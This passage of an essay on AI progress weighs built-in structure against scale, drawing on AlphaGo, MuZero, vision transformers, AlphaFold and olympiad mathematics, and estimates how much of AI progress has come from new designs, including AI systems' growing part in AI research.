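L is the error on new text and N is the number of weights in billions. The first term shrinks towards zero as the network grows, so even an infinitely large network would have an error of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of three networks of 300 million weights each, trained separately from different random starting points, gave a lower error than that, probably because each network picks up on different features of the text. Kim and colleagues estimate that with infinitely many infinitely large networks, their method would match the standard one on 5.17 times less data. A single small network trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so most of that benefit doesn't require running many networks at once.

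The largest recent gain comes from Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*. They trained networks of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, about as much language as a child hears by early adolescence. They saved many versions of a network during one long run instead of training each from scratch, and raised the step size after each save so that the next version would differ. Each new version also learned from the predictions of the one before. They then combined the versions, giving more weight to those that helped most on text not used in training.

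After 960 passes in total, the combination predicted new text as well as a standard recipe would with 12.9 times as much data. On three sets of questions about science and everyday physics, the average gain was 16-fold. Much of this came from repetition and averaging alone, since eight separately trained networks reached about a 10-fold gain.

These gains require a lot of computation. Making 960 passes over the original text involves processing about 74 times as many tokens as making a single pass over 12.9 times as much text. It's also unclear how well the methods work at larger scales. Kim and colleagues' extrapolations suggest that their gains persist with more data. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied repeated and paraphrased text in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* and found that compute becomes a poorer substitute for data as models and data sets grow. Their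 largest model had 600 million weights, so neither result settles what would happen with the biggest models.

A 12.9-fold gain closes a little over one order of magnitude of a gap usually estimated at three or four. It still weakens the sceptic's claim, in Kokotajlo's two-part test, that researchers won't find human-like data efficiency soon, especially because the gain came from fairly simple changes to training that did not draw on neuroscience. But the sceptic was thinking of jobs like running a company, and nobody has shown that a system that learns more from each page of web text would be much better at learning those jobs.

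## Built-in structure against scale in machine learning

Built-in knowledge helps most when data or computation is scarce, but AI developers can usually expect to have far more computation in a few years. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training programs by rewarding good results), thinks researchers keep forgetting this. His short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known argument that AI needs little special sauce.

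### What Sutton claimed

Sutton's main claim is that general methods that can use more computation win in the long run, and by a large margin. He means search, in which a program tries many possibilities, and learning. Researchers tend to treat their computing power as fixed, so the obvious way to get better results is to build in what they know about the subject. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a slightly longer period a method that can use more of it does better.

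According to Sutton, 70 years of AI research have repeatedly shown that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from a larger search or more learning. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

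Sutton wants researchers to build in methods for discovering things and to leave out the discoveries themselves, including simple ideas about space, objects and symmetries. Yet he says successful vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances, which are simple ideas about space and symmetry. So it isn't always clear what he would count as a general method.

A rough calculation shows what his argument needs. Suppose some piece of knowledge lets a system reach a given level with k times less compute, and that the compute available quadruples each year, as it has by some estimates for pretraining. The knowledge is then worth a head start of

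years = ln k / ln 4

A tenfold saving in compute equals about 20 months of growth in compute, and a thousandfold saving about five years. Scale therefore eventually overtakes any fixed advantage, but that is no reason to leave out built-in knowledge. If the saving stays the same at every scale, a system with both the knowledge and the extra compute will always be ahead of one with only the compute. Built-in knowledge becomes useless or harmful, as Sutton says it does, only if its advantage shrinks or reverses as systems grow.

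### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Go is a good test because the AI company DeepMind removed built-in knowledge in stages. Its first champion program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves, trained first on human experts' games, and another to estimate who was winning. The developers also gave it hand-designed features of the board, and it judged positions partly through rollouts, which are fast simulated games played to the end.

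*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, hand-designed features or rollouts. A single network, starting from random weights, suggested moves and evaluated positions. The developers still built in the rules, the 19-by-19 grid, convolution and Monte Carlo tree search.

The search explores possible continuations in a series of simulations. In each one, it starts from the current position and repeatedly chooses the move with the highest value of

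Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that this move has led to, and P is the probability the network gives the move. N is the number of earlier simulations that tried the move, ΣN is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The search therefore starts with moves the network rates as probable, and relies more on the average evaluations as simulations accumulate. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After 1,600 simulations, the program chooses among moves according to how often it tried them.

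AlphaGo Zero's search usually found better moves than its network would have chosen alone. The system played against itself and trained the network to predict both the search's choices and the winner of each game. The better network then made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. It played on four of Google's TPU AI chips, while its opponent used 48. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and reached an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Master, which used the same basic method but kept the human games and hand-designed features, was rated 4,858.

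The clearest comparison is with a network of the same design that learned only from human games. It predicted human moves better and was stronger at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours, which follows the pattern Sutton describes.

Design still mattered. When the researchers trained four networks on the same games, a newer type of convolutional network improved play by over 600 Elo points. Using one network for both moves and evaluations added about 600 more. People had to think of both changes, though neither contained any knowledge of Go.

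AlphaZero followed later that year. The rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero had used this symmetry to turn every training position into eight. Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) don't have it, so in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) stopped using it and ran all three games with almost the same settings. They kept the built-in rules, convolution and tree search. They generated games on 5,000 TPUs and trained the networks on 64 newer ones.

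In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 at Go without exploiting the board's symmetry, so that built-in knowledge wasn't necessary, at least for a program that could play so many games against itself.

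The next program, MuZero, didn't use the game's rules inside its search. AlphaZero had used them to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three uses with a learned function. It takes a possible move and the network's internal description of a position, and outputs the next internal description and any reward. The description doesn't have to look like a board, as long as it helps predict good moves, rewards and the winner. MuZero was still given the legal moves for the real position and learned from the real results of its games.

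MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero while using less computation for each position in the search. Across 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the previous best program. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of non-stop play. EfficientZero, a later modification of MuZero, learned from about two hours of play per game.

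### Marcus's objection

DeepMind said that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disagreed in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He described cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing things, innate knowledge and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing except experience, but DeepMind had supplied tree search, convolution, the layout of the board and the rules. People had also decided for which games the system would exploit the board's symmetry. To Marcus, AlphaGo showed how much researchers gain by building in the right structure.

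Marcus pointed out that DeepMind's earlier Atari program had much less built in, with no rules and no tree search. He suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go, seen it fail and not reported the failure. He had no evidence for this, but he was right that unpublished failures could make built-in structure look less important than it is.

He also expected that a system for both Atari and board games would need more innate machinery than either of DeepMind's existing programs. MuZero is partial evidence against this. It handled both kinds of game with less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero, though with more machinery than the old Atari program. But DeepMind still trained a separate copy for each game and changed some settings, such as the number of simulations per move (800 in board games and 50 in Atari).

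MuZero kept tree search, which Marcus considers innate structure and Sutton considers a general method. They can both be right, because the method is general and people also had to build it in. Tree search is a small piece of special sauce, since it takes little information to describe and works in many games. But the Monte Carlo version was hard to find, and dates only from 2006, after decades of work on computer Go.

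Marcus argues more broadly that a small set of built-in methods may be enough for one class of problems and useless for others. Board games like Go have exact rules, no hidden information and a clear winner. Without retraining, AlphaZero couldn't switch to a board of a different size or try to lose. MuZero extends the range of problems to Atari games, but it doesn't have that kind of flexibility either.

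### Chess without search

Removing search makes game-playing programs much weaker. When AlphaGo Zero's network just played the move it gave the highest probability, its rating was 3,055, more than 2,000 points lower than with search.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far a larger network could replace search in chess. They took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, or about 24 years of continuous Stockfish computation. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the evaluations. To play, the transformer rated each legal move and played the one it rated highest, without looking further ahead.

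The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess. Against other programs it was rated only 2,299, while Stockfish was rated 2,713 when given the same time per move that it had used to label the training data. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may take a better architecture rather than a larger network. The transformer did no search while playing, but it still depended on search because Stockfish had used it to label the training data.

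More recent work supports the idea that architecture still matters in chess. A transformer relies on attention, in which each part of the input draws information from the other parts, and the network learns how much weight to give them. In a sentence, nearby words usually matter most, but in chess a bishop can move between opposite corners. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) treats the 64 squares as the parts and adds a component that uses the whole position to adjust the attention between every pair of squares. The network learned which squares matter to each other without the researchers programming in how the pieces move.

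In small networks, the new component needed about 60% of the compute and weights to match a plain encoding of the squares. At the same size, it improved play by 83 Elo points. Monroe and colleagues also put a large Chessformer into Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. The program was over 100 points stronger than with a convolutional network of about the same size. For comparison, 14 months of work on Stockfish gained about 46 points.

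By the formula above, needing only 60% of the compute equals a head start of four to five months. That makes little difference to a forecast, though it is a large advantage in a chess tournament. But the 60% figure comes from networks with only a few million weights, so the saving might be smaller in large ones. The Chessformer in Leela also differed from the old network in more than this component, so the 100 points don't measure the component's value in a full-size network.

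### How many images it takes to replace convolution

A vision transformer has to learn nearly everything about pictures that convolution builds in, such as that nearby pixels usually belong together. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and gave them to a standard transformer as if they were words. At the start of training, the network had no information about which patches were next to each other. The researchers built in little knowledge of pictures beyond the patches and a procedure for adapting the network to higher resolutions.

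The transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on 1.3 million images, but they matched or beat the best convolutional networks when trained on 14 million to 300 million. The table shows how accurately the largest networks sorted ImageNet's photographs into 1,000 categories. A core-day is one day of work by one of the two cores in a TPU chip.

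| Network | Type | Accuracy on ImageNet | Training in TPU core-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Huge | Transformer | 88.6% | 2,500 |
| ViT-Large | Transformer | 87.8% | 680 |
| BiT-L | Convolutional | 87.5% | 9,900 |
| Noisy Student | Convolutional | 88.4–88.5% | 12,300 |

Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". They also warned that the training compute in the table depends on factors besides the architecture, such as the training schedule. In a more controlled comparison, transformers matched the performance of convolutional networks with a quarter to half the compute.

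Researchers later improved convolutional networks, and most of the difference disappeared. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reported that well-designed convolutional networks did at least as well as a popular type of transformer of similar size, even after training on a large data set. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on a much larger data set, using up to 110,000 core-hours on newer TPUs. They matched the published results of vision transformers with similar compute, and the best network reached 90.4% on ImageNet.

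Combining convolution and attention also worked well. *CoAtNet* (2021) described a network with both that scored 89.8%, against 89.2% for a convolutional network with similar training resources.

Convolution stops being an advantage over a plain transformer somewhere between about a million and a few hundred million images, but none of these studies found a point at which it becomes a serious handicap. That fits learning theory, because the assumptions behind convolution are roughly true of photographs and so don't rule out the right answer. Sutton's argument is stronger against older hand-designed features, which discarded information that a network could have used.

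### Proteins and built-in symmetry

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped similar techniques would help with protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the chain. But a program can't learn this by playing against itself, because there is no easy, reliable way to check a predicted shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from the roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had measured.

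AlphaFold 2's designers had little data, so they built a great deal of prior knowledge into the system. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes how it compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together during evolution. "Triangle" operations help keep the distances among any three amino acids consistent. The part that builds the final shape gives the same answer however the protein is rotated in space. In a 2020 competition, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein backbone was about 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

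AlphaFold 3 (2024) kept the triangle operations but relied less on related proteins, and its designers removed the built-in rotational symmetry. The model trains on randomly rotated examples, and it predicts a structure by starting with atoms in random places and gradually moving them into position. DeepMind had found that most of the old components for building shapes added little accuracy. They were also designed around amino acids, so they were awkward to use for DNA or drug molecules. The built-in structure had become an obstacle, as Sutton would predict. However, the new design sometimes produces a mirror image of part of a molecule, a mistake that built-in chemical rules could prevent.

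Apple's SimpleFold (2025) went further and removed the triangle operations and the comparison with related proteins. It uses mostly standard transformer blocks, with up to 3 billion weights, and came close to AlphaFold 2 on one common benchmark. But it trained on about 9 million structures, most of them predictions by earlier programs such as AlphaFold 2. It also used a language model trained on a huge number of natural protein sequences. SimpleFold therefore got much of the knowledge left out of its architecture from data instead.

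Brehmer and colleagues tested the value of symmetry more directly in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024). They trained networks to predict how simulated rigid objects move, and compared a transformer with built-in rotational symmetry to an ordinary one. The symmetric network needed less data, but the ordinary one could catch up by training for long enough on rotated copies of the examples. With equal compute, the symmetric network still did better at every budget they tested.

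### Olympiad mathematics

The history of AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, is more favourable to Sutton. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combined a small language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies hand-written rules of geometry. The engine derives everything it can from the given facts. If that doesn't produce a proof, the language model suggests a new point or line and the engine tries again. DeepMind used the engine to generate about 100 million training examples, without using any human proofs.

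AlphaGeometry combines an engine of built-in rules with a learned language model. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems. Adding the language model raised the total to 25, but the system could do only geometry.

DeepMind's AlphaProof covered other areas of mathematics. It searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and used reinforcement learning to improve from the proofs that worked. Together with an improved version of AlphaGeometry, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

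A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in the 2025 contest, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. Neither used a symbolic engine or formal checker.

This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two contests had different problems and neither company published how much compute it used. The language models were also trained on a great deal of human-written mathematics. Even so, the engine and the formal language had looked like good candidates for necessary special sauce, but within a year they turned out to be unnecessary for this purpose. A formal checker is still useful because it guarantees that a proof is correct and can provide a reliable reward for training.

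### Whether one transformer can suit every task

Transformers now do well at language, vision, chess and proteins, which suggests one set of built-in biases may be good enough for nearly everything. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* by adapting small transformers to particular tasks and checking whether the changes helped on others.

A neural network applies fixed curves to the signal between its layers of weighted sums. Without these curves, many layers could do no more than one. The researchers replaced the standard curves with adjustable ones made of straight segments. They trained the weights on one part of the data and the curves on another. Several networks shared the same curves, to keep the curves from fitting only one set of weights. The researchers then fixed the curves and trained new networks from scratch, on the same task or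 a different one.

The gains were often large on simple algorithmic tasks. For example, networks learned four-digit addition two to three times faster. Standard transformers that had learned to copy sequences of up to 10 symbols failed on longer ones, while the adapted networks did much better, though not perfectly. But the curves for one task rarely helped on another, and often made the network worse than a standard transformer. The main exceptions were closely related tasks, such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed.

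The gains were small on English text and computer code, though larger for code, and they carried over much better between data sets. Standard transformers therefore seem fairly well suited to language but poorly suited to exact procedures. This qualifies Goldblum and colleagues' argument that one general preference for simplicity can work for many kinds of problems.

If transformative AI needs both fluent language and reliable step-by-step procedures, developers may have to find an architecture that supports both. But Teney and colleagues adapted each set of curves to a single task and didn't look for a set that worked for several. They also acknowledge that their networks were tiny and that the differences may disappear with more data. A language model can write a short program to do addition, so it may not need the right bias for arithmetic in its own layers.

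### What survives, and what the famous cases may hide

In these cases, the structure that lasted usually either helped a system use more computation or specified how its input was arranged. Tree search, attention and better-connected layers did the first. Structure of the second kind described the input as a grid, a set of patches or 64 squares, and left the network to learn what the arrangement meant. Developers were most successful at removing human conclusions, such as which Go moves experts prefer or which features of a picture matter. Symmetry falls between the structure that lasted and the structure that was removed, because extra data can replace it but it often still saves compute.

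This pattern supports Shorty's view, since the lasting structure is compact and much of it works across subjects. But the cases aren't a random sample of what AI has to do. Go programs can generate unlimited games with a definite winner, and the vision researchers had hundreds of millions of labelled pictures. Nobody can run a company millions of times to produce training data. In subjects like that, developers may need built-in structure, as AlphaFold 2's designers did because they had so little data.

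The famous cases are the ones in which relying on scale worked. A laboratory that removes some structure and gets a worse system has little reason to publish, and Sutton chose his examples from problems that general methods had already solved. These cases show that scale often outperforms built-in structure eventually, but we can't learn from them how often researchers tried to rely on scale and failed.

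Finally, the more structured system often came first. AlphaGo beat a champion two years before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, AlphaFold 2 preceded SimpleFold by about five years, and AlphaGeometry came about 18 months before the general models won gold. SimpleFold was even trained on AlphaFold 2's predictions. When AI first becomes transformative may therefore depend on structure that developers later find they can do without.

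## How much of AI progress has come from new designs

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation, and their pace indicates how quickly people discover special sauce. The measured gains are large, but most seem to come from a few ideas that became much more valuable as training runs grew.

### How to measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a new method needs than an old one to reach the same performance score. If the old method needs 10²² FLOP and the new one 10²¹, the gain is tenfold.

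In an early estimate from 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to recognise images as well as AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. In 2024 Anson Ho and others estimated that the compute language models needed to reach the same performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

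Such comparisons need a test that suits both old and new models, but models now outgrow most tests within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Scores from models that took several tests link the easy tests to the hard ones.

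The researchers then relate capability to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the training recipe, including the data. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

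e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

That is well above the rate Cotra assumed in 2020. The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year in total, so a little over half of the improvement came from better recipes and the rest from more compute.

The plausible range is very wide, though, from no gain at all to 50-fold a year, mostly because k is hard to estimate. The Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of 4-fold a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20-fold. A lower k means that compute helps less, so algorithms must account for more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

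### What Anthropic disclosed

Companies rarely publish the training compute of their best models. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is at most about 330 times as much as GPT-3. Kaplan (2026) also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

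The figure includes reinforcement training as well as pretraining. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest Claude models may be exceptions that used more.

The figure also covers only the training runs, and developers use a great deal of compute for experiments and for generating training data. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. Some of that presumably paid for serving customers. Even so, working out how to do a cheap training run may be very expensive.

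### Where the gains came from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), by a team based mainly at MIT, is the most detailed attempt to trace the gains to particular ideas. The team began with ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component at a time and measure how much more compute the network needs. They tested five kinds of component in small transformers, such as the method for representing word order and the rule for updating the weights. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

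The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that a modern transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Including published estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts (using only part of the network for each token) brought the total to about 76 times, roughly 1/290 of the 2024 estimate of 22,000.

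Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some improvements save more at larger scales, which small ablations would miss. They trained three designs at a range of sizes: an LSTM, a modern transformer, and a "retro" transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017. The error of each design falls with training compute roughly as

L = E + A · F^(−a)

E is the error that no amount of compute removes, A is a constant, and a determines how fast the rest of the error shrinks as compute grows. If two designs have the same a, the better one saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If the new design has a higher exponent, a′, its advantage grows with compute F in proportion to F^(a′/a − 1). If a′ is 25% higher than a, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 1.8.

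The retro and modern transformers had nearly the same exponent, so the improvements since 2017 reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. The LSTM's exponent was clearly worse. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Another gain that depended on scale came from correcting a rule for dividing extra compute between a larger network and more data. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the rule in 2020, and it put too much into the network. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that network size and data should grow in equal proportion. The mistake wastes little compute in small training runs and more in large ones.

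The table shows the gains that Gundlach and colleagues estimated by extrapolating their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for typical training compute in 2023. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply.

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
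| All changes together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate, which may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, or many small improvements they didn't test, could explain the difference.

The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and a small error in an exponent changes the result a lot when extrapolating that far. People have also put far less work into scaling up LSTMs than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. Even so, the two changes made up most of the total when the researchers varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction.

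### A few large ideas or many small ones

These results suggest that special sauce has come mostly in large pieces. It's debatable whether the transformer counts as one piece, because attention had already improved machine translation about three years earlier, and the 2017 design combined it with several other ideas. Either way, most of the measured gain up to 2023 comes from work that researchers had finished by 2017.

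This matters for extrapolating the rate of algorithmic progress, because growth in compute alone can look like steady invention. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year, its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, even if nobody had any new ideas. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at twofold.

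For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained networks on different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The baseline, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the small gain from model design fits the earlier finding that changes since 2017 have saved little compute. Together, the two gains come to about 1.9-fold a year, far below the central estimate of sixfold.

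Better ways of choosing training data count as special sauce, though simply adding more data does not. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit posts that had enough upvotes. By 2025 developers were training a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. Ideas like these are easy to describe and test, and they don't draw on how brains work.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of it kept large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which let developers use more compute but did not necessarily reduce the amount they needed. Patel and Han also suspect that carefully filtering training text helps small networks more than large ones, which can learn from large amounts of mediocre text with little loss.

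### Whether small laboratories can find it

Inventing a good design doesn't seem to take much compute. The 7.9-fold advantage over LSTMs was visible in networks that needed about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a modern AI chip can do in a few seconds. Many of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested also came from experiments not much larger than theirs.

Recognising how good a design is can take a lot of computing power. A laboratory has to train it at several sizes to see whether its advantage grows. If it tests only small networks, it might discard an idea that makes them worse but improves large ones. The scaling rule that the Chinchilla paper corrected was wrong partly because it was based on networks that were too small.

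Large developers also gain more from a discovery, whoever makes it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over roughly a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from computer chips over ten years. At the frontier, the same ideas reduce the compute needed by a factor of thousands compared with an LSTM. So a small laboratory could find the next important design, but a company with a lot of compute would probably be the first to show how valuable it is. If compute grew more slowly, developers would probably also find such designs more slowly, and the gains from existing designs would probably slow too.

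### Abilities that old methods never reached

An efficiency gain compares how much compute the old and new designs need to reach the same target, so it exists only if the old design can reach that target. If nobody has trained a model with the old design at the necessary scale, the comparison depends on an extrapolation that may be wrong. A large estimated gain therefore doesn't show that the old design could have done everything the new one does.

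The reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 show the difficulty. To train one, developers start with a pretrained language model and have it write out long chains of steps to solve problems in subjects like mathematics and programming. A program checks the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to use the kinds of steps that led to correct ones. The trained model can then use more computation on a hard problem by reasoning for longer.

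Pretraining loss, the error in predicting text, doesn't reflect this improvement. The table's figures come from Kaplan's post, as given in 机器之心's Chinese report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Capability is the score on Anthropic's version of an index based on Ho and colleagues' method.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
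| o3 (reasoning) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o1 or o3, but less capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the evaluation set-ups differed, so small differences in capability may not mean much.

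Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though the models cost more to run. The estimate is a useful average across tests, but it doesn't show that a non-reasoning model trained with ten times the compute would have solved the same problems, and GPT-4.5's score is a reason to doubt that it would have.

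The change was also large enough that someone who extrapolated the trend in September 2024 would have underestimated the next year's progress. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models. These models can't explain the whole acceleration if it began in April, but that date is only an estimate.

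Reasoning training is an encouraging example for Shorty. It was an important missing ingredient, yet the basic idea takes only a few sentences to describe, and developers found it within a few years of having language models good enough to use it on. But one success can't show that the next missing ingredient will be as easy to find.

### AI systems that improve AI

Kokotajlo argues that machines can use compute to search for designs that people have missed. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is a modest example. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve sped up one important operation in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It found a better way to divide up large calculations, which saved time but didn't make the network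 learn more from each FLOP.

AI has since taken on a much larger part of the research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating how much this had sped up work at Anthropic, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

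The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A faster pace on well-defined tasks is also compatible with AI doing a lot of routine research but having few original ideas.

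The timing may have another explanation. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In that case, much of the apparent effect of AI systems doing research would actually come from one human discovery.

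Even if AI researchers are responsible, they need computers to run their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubled research labour and compute stayed the same, progress would speed up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Doubling the speed of progress through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. A company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to buy them more compute, and Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half.

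Automated AI researchers may be best at improving data, the kind of progress that has mattered most since 2019. Patel and Han mention Ryan Greenblatt's observation that an automated researcher could have found many past improvements in data by testing one data set against another. A new architecture is harder to find this way if its advantage appears only in expensive training runs.

This limit matters most if AI starts improving algorithms much faster than companies can build data centres. Past gains would then overstate how much AI could improve algorithms, because compute was growing at the same time. Davidson (2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*) thinks the overstatement is probably small if companies compare each new model with the previous year's. In his example, a 2026 model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP performs as well as 2025 algorithms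 would with 10²⁶, a 3.3-fold gain. If the company had used the new algorithms with only the previous year's 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. Davidson invented these numbers and wants AI companies to publish the real ones.

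## What today's AI systems show and what critics say is missing

By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous conjectures and could finish software projects that take a skilled person a week. Companies built them by extending methods that were mostly known when Kokotajlo wrote his essay, which supports Shorty's view. Several prominent researchers still think these systems lack something essential, but they disagree about what it is.

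### How companies build a leading model

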